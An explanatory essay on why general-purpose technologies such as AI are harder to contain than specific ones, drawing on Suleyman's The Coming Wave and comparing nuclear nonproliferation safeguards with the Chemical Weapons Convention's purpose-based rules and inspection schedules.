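# Regulating omni-use and specific technologies: why general-purpose capability is harder to contain

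## Specific and omni-use technologies, and what containment means

Governments license drivers, inspect reactors, ban some poisons outright and leave most software alone. How they regulate a technology depends partly on how dangerous it is and partly on how many things people can do with it. A nuclear weapon and a computer illustrate the second factor, which gets less attention.

A regulator can forbid almost everything to do with nuclear weapons, including building, testing, owning and selling them. Nobody has found a civilian use for the bomb, apart from some Cold War schemes to dig canals and harbours with explosions, so a total ban on private ownership costs the economy nothing. The ban is also enforceable, because every bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce.

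The same regulator could not forbid computers without shutting down hospitals and banks. It can forbid certain acts, such as fraud or breaking into other people's machines, but someone planning a fraud can use the same model of laptop as a neighbour doing her accounts, so enforcement tends to come after the harm. A government can also restrict the most powerful machines, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of advanced chips to China. But a rule like that sorts computers by speed rather than purpose, so it also restricts buyers with harmless plans.

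### Four kinds of technology

A *specific*, or narrow, technology has one purpose or a few closely related ones. Nuclear weapons are among the purest examples.

A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. A gas centrifuge, for example, spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. A plant full of centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if the operators carry the separation much further, material for a bomb. This is a serious problem, but an inspector knows both possible uses before entering the building. The label is sometimes used more loosely. A comparison of nuclear weapons and AI by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists both as dual use and only AI as general purpose. The dual-use label is right for nuclear technology as a whole but fits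 the weapon itself less well, and either way it covers things that a regulator would have to treat quite differently.

The concept of a *general-purpose technology* comes from economics. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave it three characteristics: the technology spreads through most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity has all three. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe bases his own definition on the first and third, and says continuing improvement makes a general-purpose technology more transformative. His examples include printing, steam engines, motor vehicles, aviation and computers. Dafoe adds that these technologies are also dual-use, that their peaceful and dangerous applications are often hard to separate, and that arms control is especially difficult when they are.

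An *omni-use* technology is so general that nobody can list all its uses, helpful and harmful, in advance. One example is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to produce more. The same model can draft a will, explain a rash, and write code for repairing a website or breaking into one. Its developer can't list every use because users can invent new ones by typing a request.

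The fourth term, "omni-use", adds a little to the third, though the difference is one of degree, since electricity also has uses that nobody foresaw. Electricity does nothing until somebody builds an appliance, and a regulator can write one standard for kettles and another for pylons. With a language model, a user can get from the general technology to a particular use by writing a sentence. The economists' term describes what a technology does to an economy, while "omni-use" describes how hard it would be to write down what to forbid. The man who popularised "omni-use" does not separate the two terms sharply.

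### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI business. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Michael Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and eventually spread widely. They call this spread a wave when it centres on a new general-purpose technology, and they expect AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, to make up the next one. Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a set of extracts from the book, counts twenty-four general-purpose technologies in all of human history: seven arrived in the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. The acceleration is striking, but the list counts the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals as separate technologies,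 and a different way of counting could have produced a different curve.

Second, inventors lose control of what they invent. A chapter reprinted in Rowe (2025), *FROM THE PAGE*, gives several examples. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers just wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. Suleyman calls this combination of spread and unexpected consequences the containment problem.

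In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs remark that professional historians of technology "would criticize the wave metaphor as simplistic". They name no historian and do not develop the point, so the remark alone does little to refute the book's account of history. A plausible reason for the criticism is that a wave arrives whatever people do. Anyone who takes waves as the model will see each restriction as a delay and treat the cases where restriction worked as exceptions.

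Suleyman does cite cases of successful containment: nuclear non-proliferation, the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. According to the extracts in Principus, he discounts these successes because they generally concern "highly specific technologies". The Montreal Protocol fits that description badly, because the chemicals were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Governments still got rid of them, helped by the arrival of substitutes. So either "specific" includes a family of products with several large markets, or a good substitute can matter more than the number of uses. The wave picture doesn't show which explanation is right, but the individual cases might.

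Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that four features of the coming technologies make them harder to contain: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small actor can have an enormous effect. The book's most alarming example is a bench-top machine that prints DNA and costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. At a seminar Suleyman attended, a professor concluded that a single person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The falling price of the machines gives this claim some support but does not show that one person could do it.

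Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies improve and branch out. In *The AI power paradox*, an essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, Suleyman (2023) writes that OpenAI's first large language model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and that its fourth-generation model, five years later, reportedly had more than a trillion. He and Bremmer also report that open-source teams took only three years to match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Shrinking models are harder for regulators to handle than growing ones, because a rule that applies only above a certain size will miss a small model that does the same work a few years later.

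The essay illustrates omni-use by noting that "the same systems that drive cars can drive tanks". The book attributes omni-use to generality, calling the technologies "inherently general and therefore omni-use".

Autonomy, the last feature, is the degree to which a technology keeps acting without a person directing each step. Suleyman regards it as the real novelty. In a passage that Principus reproduces, he writes that omni-use and asymmetry belong to all technology to some extent, but autonomy does not. This seems a bit too strong, since a landmine acts with no operator present, and so does a rabbit released on an island without predators. AI may be new in that it can pursue a goal through steps its owner did not foresee, which neither a landmine nor a rabbit does in quite the same sense.

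The book asks readers to look at each feature through "the lens of containability", and one can turn the features into four questions about any technology. Would banning its harmful uses also block the beneficial ones? How much harm could one buyer do before anyone responds? Will a rule that fits it today still fit in three years? Would it stop if its owner walked away? For a nuclear weapon, the answers are reassuring except the one about harm, which is terrible. None of the four is obviously reassuring for a language model that can act on its own.

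### What counts as containment

"Containment" was once the name of the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes. Suleyman told Axios that he does not see technology as that sort of adversary, but that keeping control of AI will take a master plan on a similar time scale.

His definition of containment in the chapter that Rowe reprints is demanding. It is the power to control, limit and, where necessary, shut down a technology, whether it is still in the laboratory or already in use. Under some circumstances it includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. Elsewhere the book defines it more broadly. Boston's discussion of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, quotes a passage that describes containment as interlinked "technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" for keeping technology under society's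 control. Nearly every society has some of these mechanisms, whereas the first definition requires a power that a society either has or lacks.

A reviewer in the Raspberry Pi Official Magazine objects that "containment" comes to mean something much closer to regulation in the book, and that people have contained guns, cars, chemical weapons and electrical installations in that sense many times. The lesson of history would then be that regulation is imperfect and slow "but often ultimately effective".

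The objection is sound. Traffic law has made cars much safer, yet no government could now eliminate them, so cars are contained under the broad definition but not under the demanding one. Under the demanding definition, the claim that general technologies are harder to contain is close to trivial, since nobody can switch off electricity. Whether the claim holds under the broad definition is an open question, because household wiring is universal and yet rather safe in countries that enforce their codes.

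Containment has degrees. The strongest is to keep a technology from spreading at all. The next is the power to deny it to particular people, stop a particular use or redirect research, which is roughly what Boston takes containment to require. The weakest is a set of rules that make ordinary use safer while the technology spreads everywhere. Containment can fail in the strongest sense and do well in the weakest, so reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

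Suleyman puts most of his hope for containment in the nation-state. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for an American military journal, agree with him about the problem but argue that containment has to be international, because almost anyone could eventually use Chinese or American advances. Suleyman and Bremmer come close to conceding this in their essay, where they see little use in regulating AI in some countries while others leave it unregulated. A government may therefore contain a technology at home, in the second or third degree, and still do little to reduce the risk it faces from abroad.

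Stricter containment is not always better, even on Suleyman and Bhaskar's account. They worry that governments frightened of catastrophe will resort to mass surveillance, and that societies that stop developing technology altogether will stagnate and perhaps collapse.

### Three claims and three properties

Suleyman's argument, together with the wider debate on regulating AI, yields three claims that one can hold up against actual cases.

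1. Omni-use technologies are harder to contain than specific ones.
2. Regulating them nevertheless matters more.
3. The greater a technology's offensive potential or autonomy, the stricter the containment it needs.

Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, quote Suleyman's prediction that containing something like AI will always be "much harder than containing a constrained, single-task technology". This could be true for two reasons. A ban on harmful uses may also block useful ones, and so lose their benefits. And a technology with many uses attracts many users, each with a reason to resist the rule or get around it. Suleyman also expects the number of developers to grow. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said that only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and that 200 million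 people might be able to within a decade. The forecast assumes that the price of computing keeps falling exponentially.

The second claim rests on the idea that a powerful technology spreads into every part of life, so its problems grow along with its capabilities. This is a reason to regulate it, though less clearly a reason to regulate it ahead of a narrow technology that could kill millions.

The third claim concerns how much containment a technology needs, not how much is achievable. Together with the first, it implies that technologies that are general, dangerous and autonomous most need containment and are also the hardest to contain. *The Coming Wave* closes its opening chapter with the statement that containment does not look possible and yet must be. But needing containment is no evidence that anyone can achieve it, and Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the book's proposals "deeply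 naive and unrealistic" largely for this reason.

Testing the claims requires separating three properties. Generality is the range of things people can do with a technology. Offensive potential is how much harm it lets a user do, compared with what it adds to defence. Autonomy is how far it keeps acting or spreading without direction. Offensive potential is similar to Suleyman's asymmetry but not identical. A cheap machine that let one village doctor produce vaccines for a whole country would be highly asymmetric and almost entirely defensive. Hyper-evolution is relevant to all three properties because it mainly affects how long any given rule stays useful.

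A technology can be general, useful for attack or autonomous without being all three. Electricity is extremely general, but it adds fairly little to an attacker's powers and does nothing by itself. A nuclear weapon is narrow and devastating, and it does nothing until someone launches it. A gene drive, a genetic change that passes itself on to nearly all of an organism's offspring, may have a purpose as narrow as suppressing one species of mosquito, yet after release it spreads through the wild population without further help. Encryption and hacking tools are both software, but encryption mostly protects people, including everyone who shops online, while hacking tools exist largely to get past protection. Many toxic chemicals are also ordinary industrial ingredients. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, is general and autonomous, and its offensive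 potential depends on how capable the model is.

This spread is why these cases were chosen. Encryption is mainly defensive, but it should still be hard to contain if generality alone makes containment hard. If autonomy alone calls for strict control, the gene drive should need it even though it does only one thing.

The comparison is far from an experiment, because the cases also differ in ways unrelated to the three properties. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points to the most troublesome difference, which is that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places, whereas people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely. This difference would remain even if the AI model could do only one thing, because a narrow program is as easy to copy as a general one. So if states have kept control of the bomb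 but lose control of AI, generality may be only part of the reason. Narrow software, such as a tool for breaking into one kind of phone, is therefore a better test of the first claim than the bomb is.

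## Nuclear weapons: control through a scarce material

Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium in a form that is scarce because producing it takes an expensive plant and years of practice. Uranium itself is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, so nobody could control nuclear weapons by guarding the ore. International inspectors begin full accounting only once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

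### Two ways to make a bomb's core

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain it. One is uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a bomb maker has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually with long series of centrifuges, in a process called enrichment. The other main bomb material, plutonium, hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a bomb maker then has to extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

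James Acton, in a chapter of Harris (2016), *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, treats enrichment and reprocessing as the most sensitive processes in the nuclear industry. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent uranium-235, though a practical warhead needs 80 per cent or more. Other bomb materials exist, and the United States has tested warheads containing uranium-233, but they have played little part so far. Almost anyone who wants a bomb must therefore enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, or get the product from someone who does.

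In 2013, fifteen states operated enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or both. About 110 states could make at least some of the other components of nuclear facilities, so the choke point is enrichment and reprocessing, not nuclear engineering in general. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a useful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. A determined government can raise that much, but few private groups can. Experts disagree about whether terrorists could build a weapon from stolen material, but most agree that terrorists could not make the material themselves.

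### Weighing and counting

Fissile material is unusually easy to audit because any uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to come out in either the product or the waste. Suppose a plant takes in ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 1,220 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium at 3.67 per cent, which contains 45 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 8,780 kilograms are waste at 0.3 per cent and should contain the remaining 26. If the waste contains only 16, either the measurements are wrong or someone has taken ten kilograms.

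The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this sort of bookkeeping through checks it calls *safeguards*, which it applied in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. To decide how large a loss matters, it uses the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else.

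| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds such as oxide; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |
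| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Inspectors use the amounts to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect, and the times to decide how often to check. A store of plutonium metal needs far more frequent visits than a store of fresh reactor fuel. Inspectors look for the sudden removal of a whole significant quantity, and for an operator taking a little at a time over the year. They take samples, compare records, seal containers and install cameras. They also have to consider whether the operator has put dummy fuel in the racks or borrowed real fuel from another plant for the inspection.

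The thresholds are debatable. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it chronically underfunded already. Large plants are harder to monitor because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. At a reprocessing plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a one per cent error would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help, but inspectors can offer only statistical confidence that no material is missing.

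Safeguards also can't physically stop anyone. Acton's chapter in Harris repeats a common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks, because they deter a government only if it expects to get caught and to suffer for it.

Suppliers also restrict exports. In 1971 a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, began work on a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment, which members export only if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and a second one for equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. Such equipment is harder to control. Pressure sensors, for example, are needed in centrifuge plants but also in many other factories. Suppliers can also sell a machine without revealing how it works. Enrichment plants in the United States and France use centrifuges designed by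 Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, under a "black box" arrangement that keeps the classified details from the operator.

### The treaty and its record

Most of this rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian technology and efforts towards disarmament.

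In the 1960 presidential campaign, before the treaty existed, John F. Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. As president in March 1963, he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

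Kennedy was warning of what would happen if governments did nothing, so comparing his forecast with the outcome cannot show how much the treaty achieved. Still, many countries that could have built a bomb stopped early. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as having only explored the option, while Brazil and Argentina pursued it to a limited extent. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003. South Africa is the only country to have built its own weapons and then given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil, which they had never fully controlled.

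India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only country to have built its first bomb after joining. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in more than half a century only one member has gone on to build a bomb. That is a good record, but safeguards deserve only part of the credit. Montgomery thinks many of the abandoned programmes stalled because the governments had no clear reason to continue. Acton, in Harris, adds that the superpowers pressured reluctant allies into renouncing the bomb. A country under an American security guarantee had less need of a bomb and more to lose by building one, regardless of how scarce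 uranium-235 was.

Diplomacy around the treaty is now going badly. In May 2026 its members ended their five-yearly review without an agreed document for the third time in a row; the last was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Jiji Press attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, whereas Mark Goodman, in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), attributes it to a deadlock over Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, and Geo News reports that the negotiators dropped a direct call for the two countries to start talks on a successor.

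None of this creates another nuclear state, and New START limited countries that already had the bomb. But the other members gave up nuclear weapons of their own partly in return for the promise of disarmament. In 1969 an American official assured Henry Kissinger that this promise was "an essentially hortatory statement", and members who have waited since 1970 for disarmament may well have come to the same view.

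### Is enrichment a specific technology?

Nuclear weapons have one purpose, but the nonproliferation regime mostly controls dual-use technology such as centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Nearly all operating power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, so a government that wants to ban bombs everywhere has to decide what to do about a legitimate fuel industry.

Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than it appears from the percentages alone. Natural uranium contains about 140 heavier atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for reactor fuel, there are 26. At 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, there is only one heavier atom for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Enriching uranium for a reactor therefore removes most of the unwanted atoms.

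Engineers measure the effort as *separative work*. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its fraction *x* of uranium-235:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x]

The work of enrichment is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the uranium that went in. Suppose the plant discards waste at 0.3 per cent, and any leftovers from further enrichment return to it at the natural concentration. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent for reactor fuel then takes about 73 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Enriching it to 20 per cent takes 92 per cent of that work, and to 60 per cent takes 98 per cent. A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore lawfully done nearly three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a set of bombs.

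Safeguards cope with this by checking what the plant does as well as how much uranium it holds. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design and take samples, which a laboratory tests for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. This works fairly well in plants they can enter. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA also began looking for undeclared plants. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives it more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept the protocol. Certain military uses are also exempt from safeguards. For example, a state without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel submarines, as long as it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to turn the uranium into weapons.

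Iran has exposed a more basic weakness. Until June 2025, inspectors visited its facilities almost daily and knew that it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran denies seeking a weapon.

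In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. It later let them into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and a second war began in February 2026. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that by November 2026 the IAEA could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms that was less enriched, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants, and its exact location remains unconfirmed. Vered Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit and the bombing began.

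Safeguards had given warning of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but the response was a problem. Bombing may have set the programme back, but it also ended the accounting of nuclear material, so nobody outside Iran can now say by how much. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows a member to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* describes a bill to do so.

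### Purpose, scarcity, cost and visibility

Nuclear weapons were easy to prohibit because they have only one purpose, so a warhead found in a non-nuclear state has no innocent explanation. The narrow range of civilian uses also helped. According to Acton's chapter in Harris, enrichment accounts for no more than about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most countries with reactors can buy fuel instead of making it, giving up some independence but very little prosperity.

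A ban that demands little of anyone must still be enforceable, and the physical properties of the material were the main reason this one was. The best evidence is a case in which the designs leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Not all of these customers moved quickly, because the plans were incomplete and the buyers lacked the practical knowledge that engineers gain by building the machines. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler ones themselves. The distinctive parts also exposed the network. American and British intelligence tracked them from the factory to a ship bound for Libya, which led to its interception in 2003.

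Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. This is somewhat overstated, given that Pakistan has the bomb and that Iran and North Korea both enrich uranium with descendants of the stolen designs. But he is right that customers who had the plans were still far from producing enriched uranium. They needed special metals, precise machining and a hall full of centrifuges, and the heat from such a hall probably helped reveal a secret North Korean plant. Cost also limited the plausible bomb makers to a few dozen governments, which the IAEA could monitor far more easily than a million small workshops.

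These advantages could shrink even though the bomb will still have only one purpose. Two years for a simple centrifuge is not long, and Acton expects more countries to become able to enrich without help. Newer methods may also be harder to detect. GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese company, said a laser enrichment plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, which would also make a secret plant easier to hide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed such a plant in 2012 and left proliferation to the rest of the government, which did not take it up. The company commissioned an assessment of the proliferation risk, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

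## Toxic chemicals: a treaty that bans purposes

In the First World War, armies killed soldiers with chlorine and phosgene. Waterworks now disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use phosgene to make plastics. A government that guarded these gases as closely as plutonium would have to shut down much of its chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, therefore bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose rather than banning the substances outright.

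### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

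The treaty permits toxic chemicals for a broad range of purposes, including industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as riot control. Armed forces may also use them for jobs that don't depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets.

Chlorine at a waterworks passes the tests of both intention and quantity. The same chlorine in a bomb fails the test of intention. A laboratory with enough nerve agent to supply an artillery brigade fails the test of quantity, even if its research project is genuine.

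The definition names no substance, so it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. If a chemist designs a new poison next year and a defence ministry orders five tonnes of it for shells, those five tonnes are an illegal weapon from the start, without any amendment to the treaty. The definition applies regardless of a chemical's origin, so it also covers poisons from plants and animals.

Inspectors can't see intentions, but they can measure how much of a chemical a site holds, check the surrounding equipment and sales records, and judge whether the stated purpose explains what they found. Hardware is sometimes easier to judge. The treaty also bans munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, even empty ones, because an empty gas bomb, like a nuclear warhead, has almost no innocent explanation.

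### Three schedules and what they leave out

Nobody could inspect every site that holds a toxic chemical, so three lists, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a listed chemical can be legal and an unlisted one illegal. The schedules sort chemicals by danger and commercial importance. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no permitted use. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large quantities, but it may well make Schedule 3 chemicals on that scale.

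| Category | Example | Members must declare | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison | Facilities making more than 100 g a year for research or medicine, or any amount for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Sites making, processing or consuming more than 1 tonne a year | Sites above 10 tonnes |
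| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Acetone | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year in total | The same sites |
| Chlorine | – | Nothing, unless it is held as a weapon | No routine visits |

Some declaration thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. The threshold is one kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating drug in Schedule 2, and 30 tonnes for unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

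Schedule 1 comes closest to a ban on substances. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and must make most of what it needs in a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. Even so, members had to make an exception for medical use. A country must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but a later amendment lets it send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes and report the transfer the same day.

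Chlorine is on none of the schedules and, being an element, isn't an organic chemical either. Adding it to Schedule 3 would achieve little, because only producers file Schedule 3 declarations, and they report their output in wide ranges, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. A few dozen cylinders missing from a depot would not show up. If one member suspects another of filling bombs with chlorine, it can request a *challenge inspection* of the site, and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

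The schedules also go out of date, even though an entry can cover a whole family of chemicals. The 47 entries cover at least 2,236 chemicals, the number that members declared between 1997 and 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) distributed by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Yet none of the entries covered the Novichok nerve agents in 2018, when, according to Britain, Russian operatives used one in Britain in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The general purpose criterion already made the agent illegal, because murder is not a permitted purpose, but a laboratory making it for research did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

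Members closed that gap in 2019 by adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the schedules, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), and it came into force in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent. Britain says Russia was responsible and "highly likely" killed Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any schedule, but Article II covers it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the poisons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies the accusations.

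Better schedules would probably not have prevented these attacks. A laboratory may make nearly 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical each year for research without declaring it, and an assassin needs far less. The thresholds are suited to detecting production for armies, which need tonnes.

### A plant that makes thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is both an ordinary solvent for inks and dyes and a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose a plant can make 150 tonnes a year but makes 60. It sells 40 tonnes to domestic ink manufacturers, exports 15 and uses 5 on site.

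At 60 tonnes, the plant is well above the declaration threshold. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires its government to declare the plant's owner, address, building, main activities and capacity, and whether the equipment also makes other products. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the government must report how much the plant made, used and exported, the purposes, the kinds of buyer, and the countries that received the exports. It must also report the next year's planned production in advance. If the plant then receives an unexpected order, the government must declare the extra production at least five days before it starts.

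The plant is also above the inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. Inspectors should make their first visit within a year of the first declaration, and they may come up to twice a year. They give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. They compare the company's records with the declaration, follow the pipes from the feed tanks past the reaction vessels to the storage tanks, check the waste, and take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

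If the records agree and the samples are clean, the inspectors can conclude that the plant's activities match its declaration and report that they found no sign of mustard gas. The records won't balance as neatly as uranium accounts, because a chemical plant turns one substance into another and loses some along the way. The 90 tonnes of unused capacity are harder to interpret. Ink may be selling badly, or the owner may want to be able to raise production quickly for an army, and the pipes would look the same in either case.

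The inspectors also learn little about the customers. An ink manufacturer that uses more than a tonne a year must be declared separately, and above 10 tonnes it can expect inspections too. But if the 40 tonnes went to fifty firms that bought 800 kilograms each, none would have to be declared. Control would then depend on national law and accurate invoices. Exports are somewhat safer, because members may send Schedule 2 chemicals only to other members.

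The OPCW randomly selects which Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemical sites to inspect, with some weighting for risk and geography. It gives five days' notice and stays for a day. Each year a country receives at most three of these inspections plus one for every twenty declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. In a country with 1,000 such sites, the average plant could therefore expect a visit every fifty years. According to NACWC (2024), India reached the maximum in 2014 and 2017, and 217 of its 383 industry inspections from 1997 to June 2024 were at plants making unscheduled chemicals. Inspectors visit these plants because a versatile one could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

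### Stockpiles, Syria and the position in 2026

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its own, the last one remaining at the time, in 2023. The chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War are a separate problem. Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them, and the next is in 2027, according to the Chinese delegation quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

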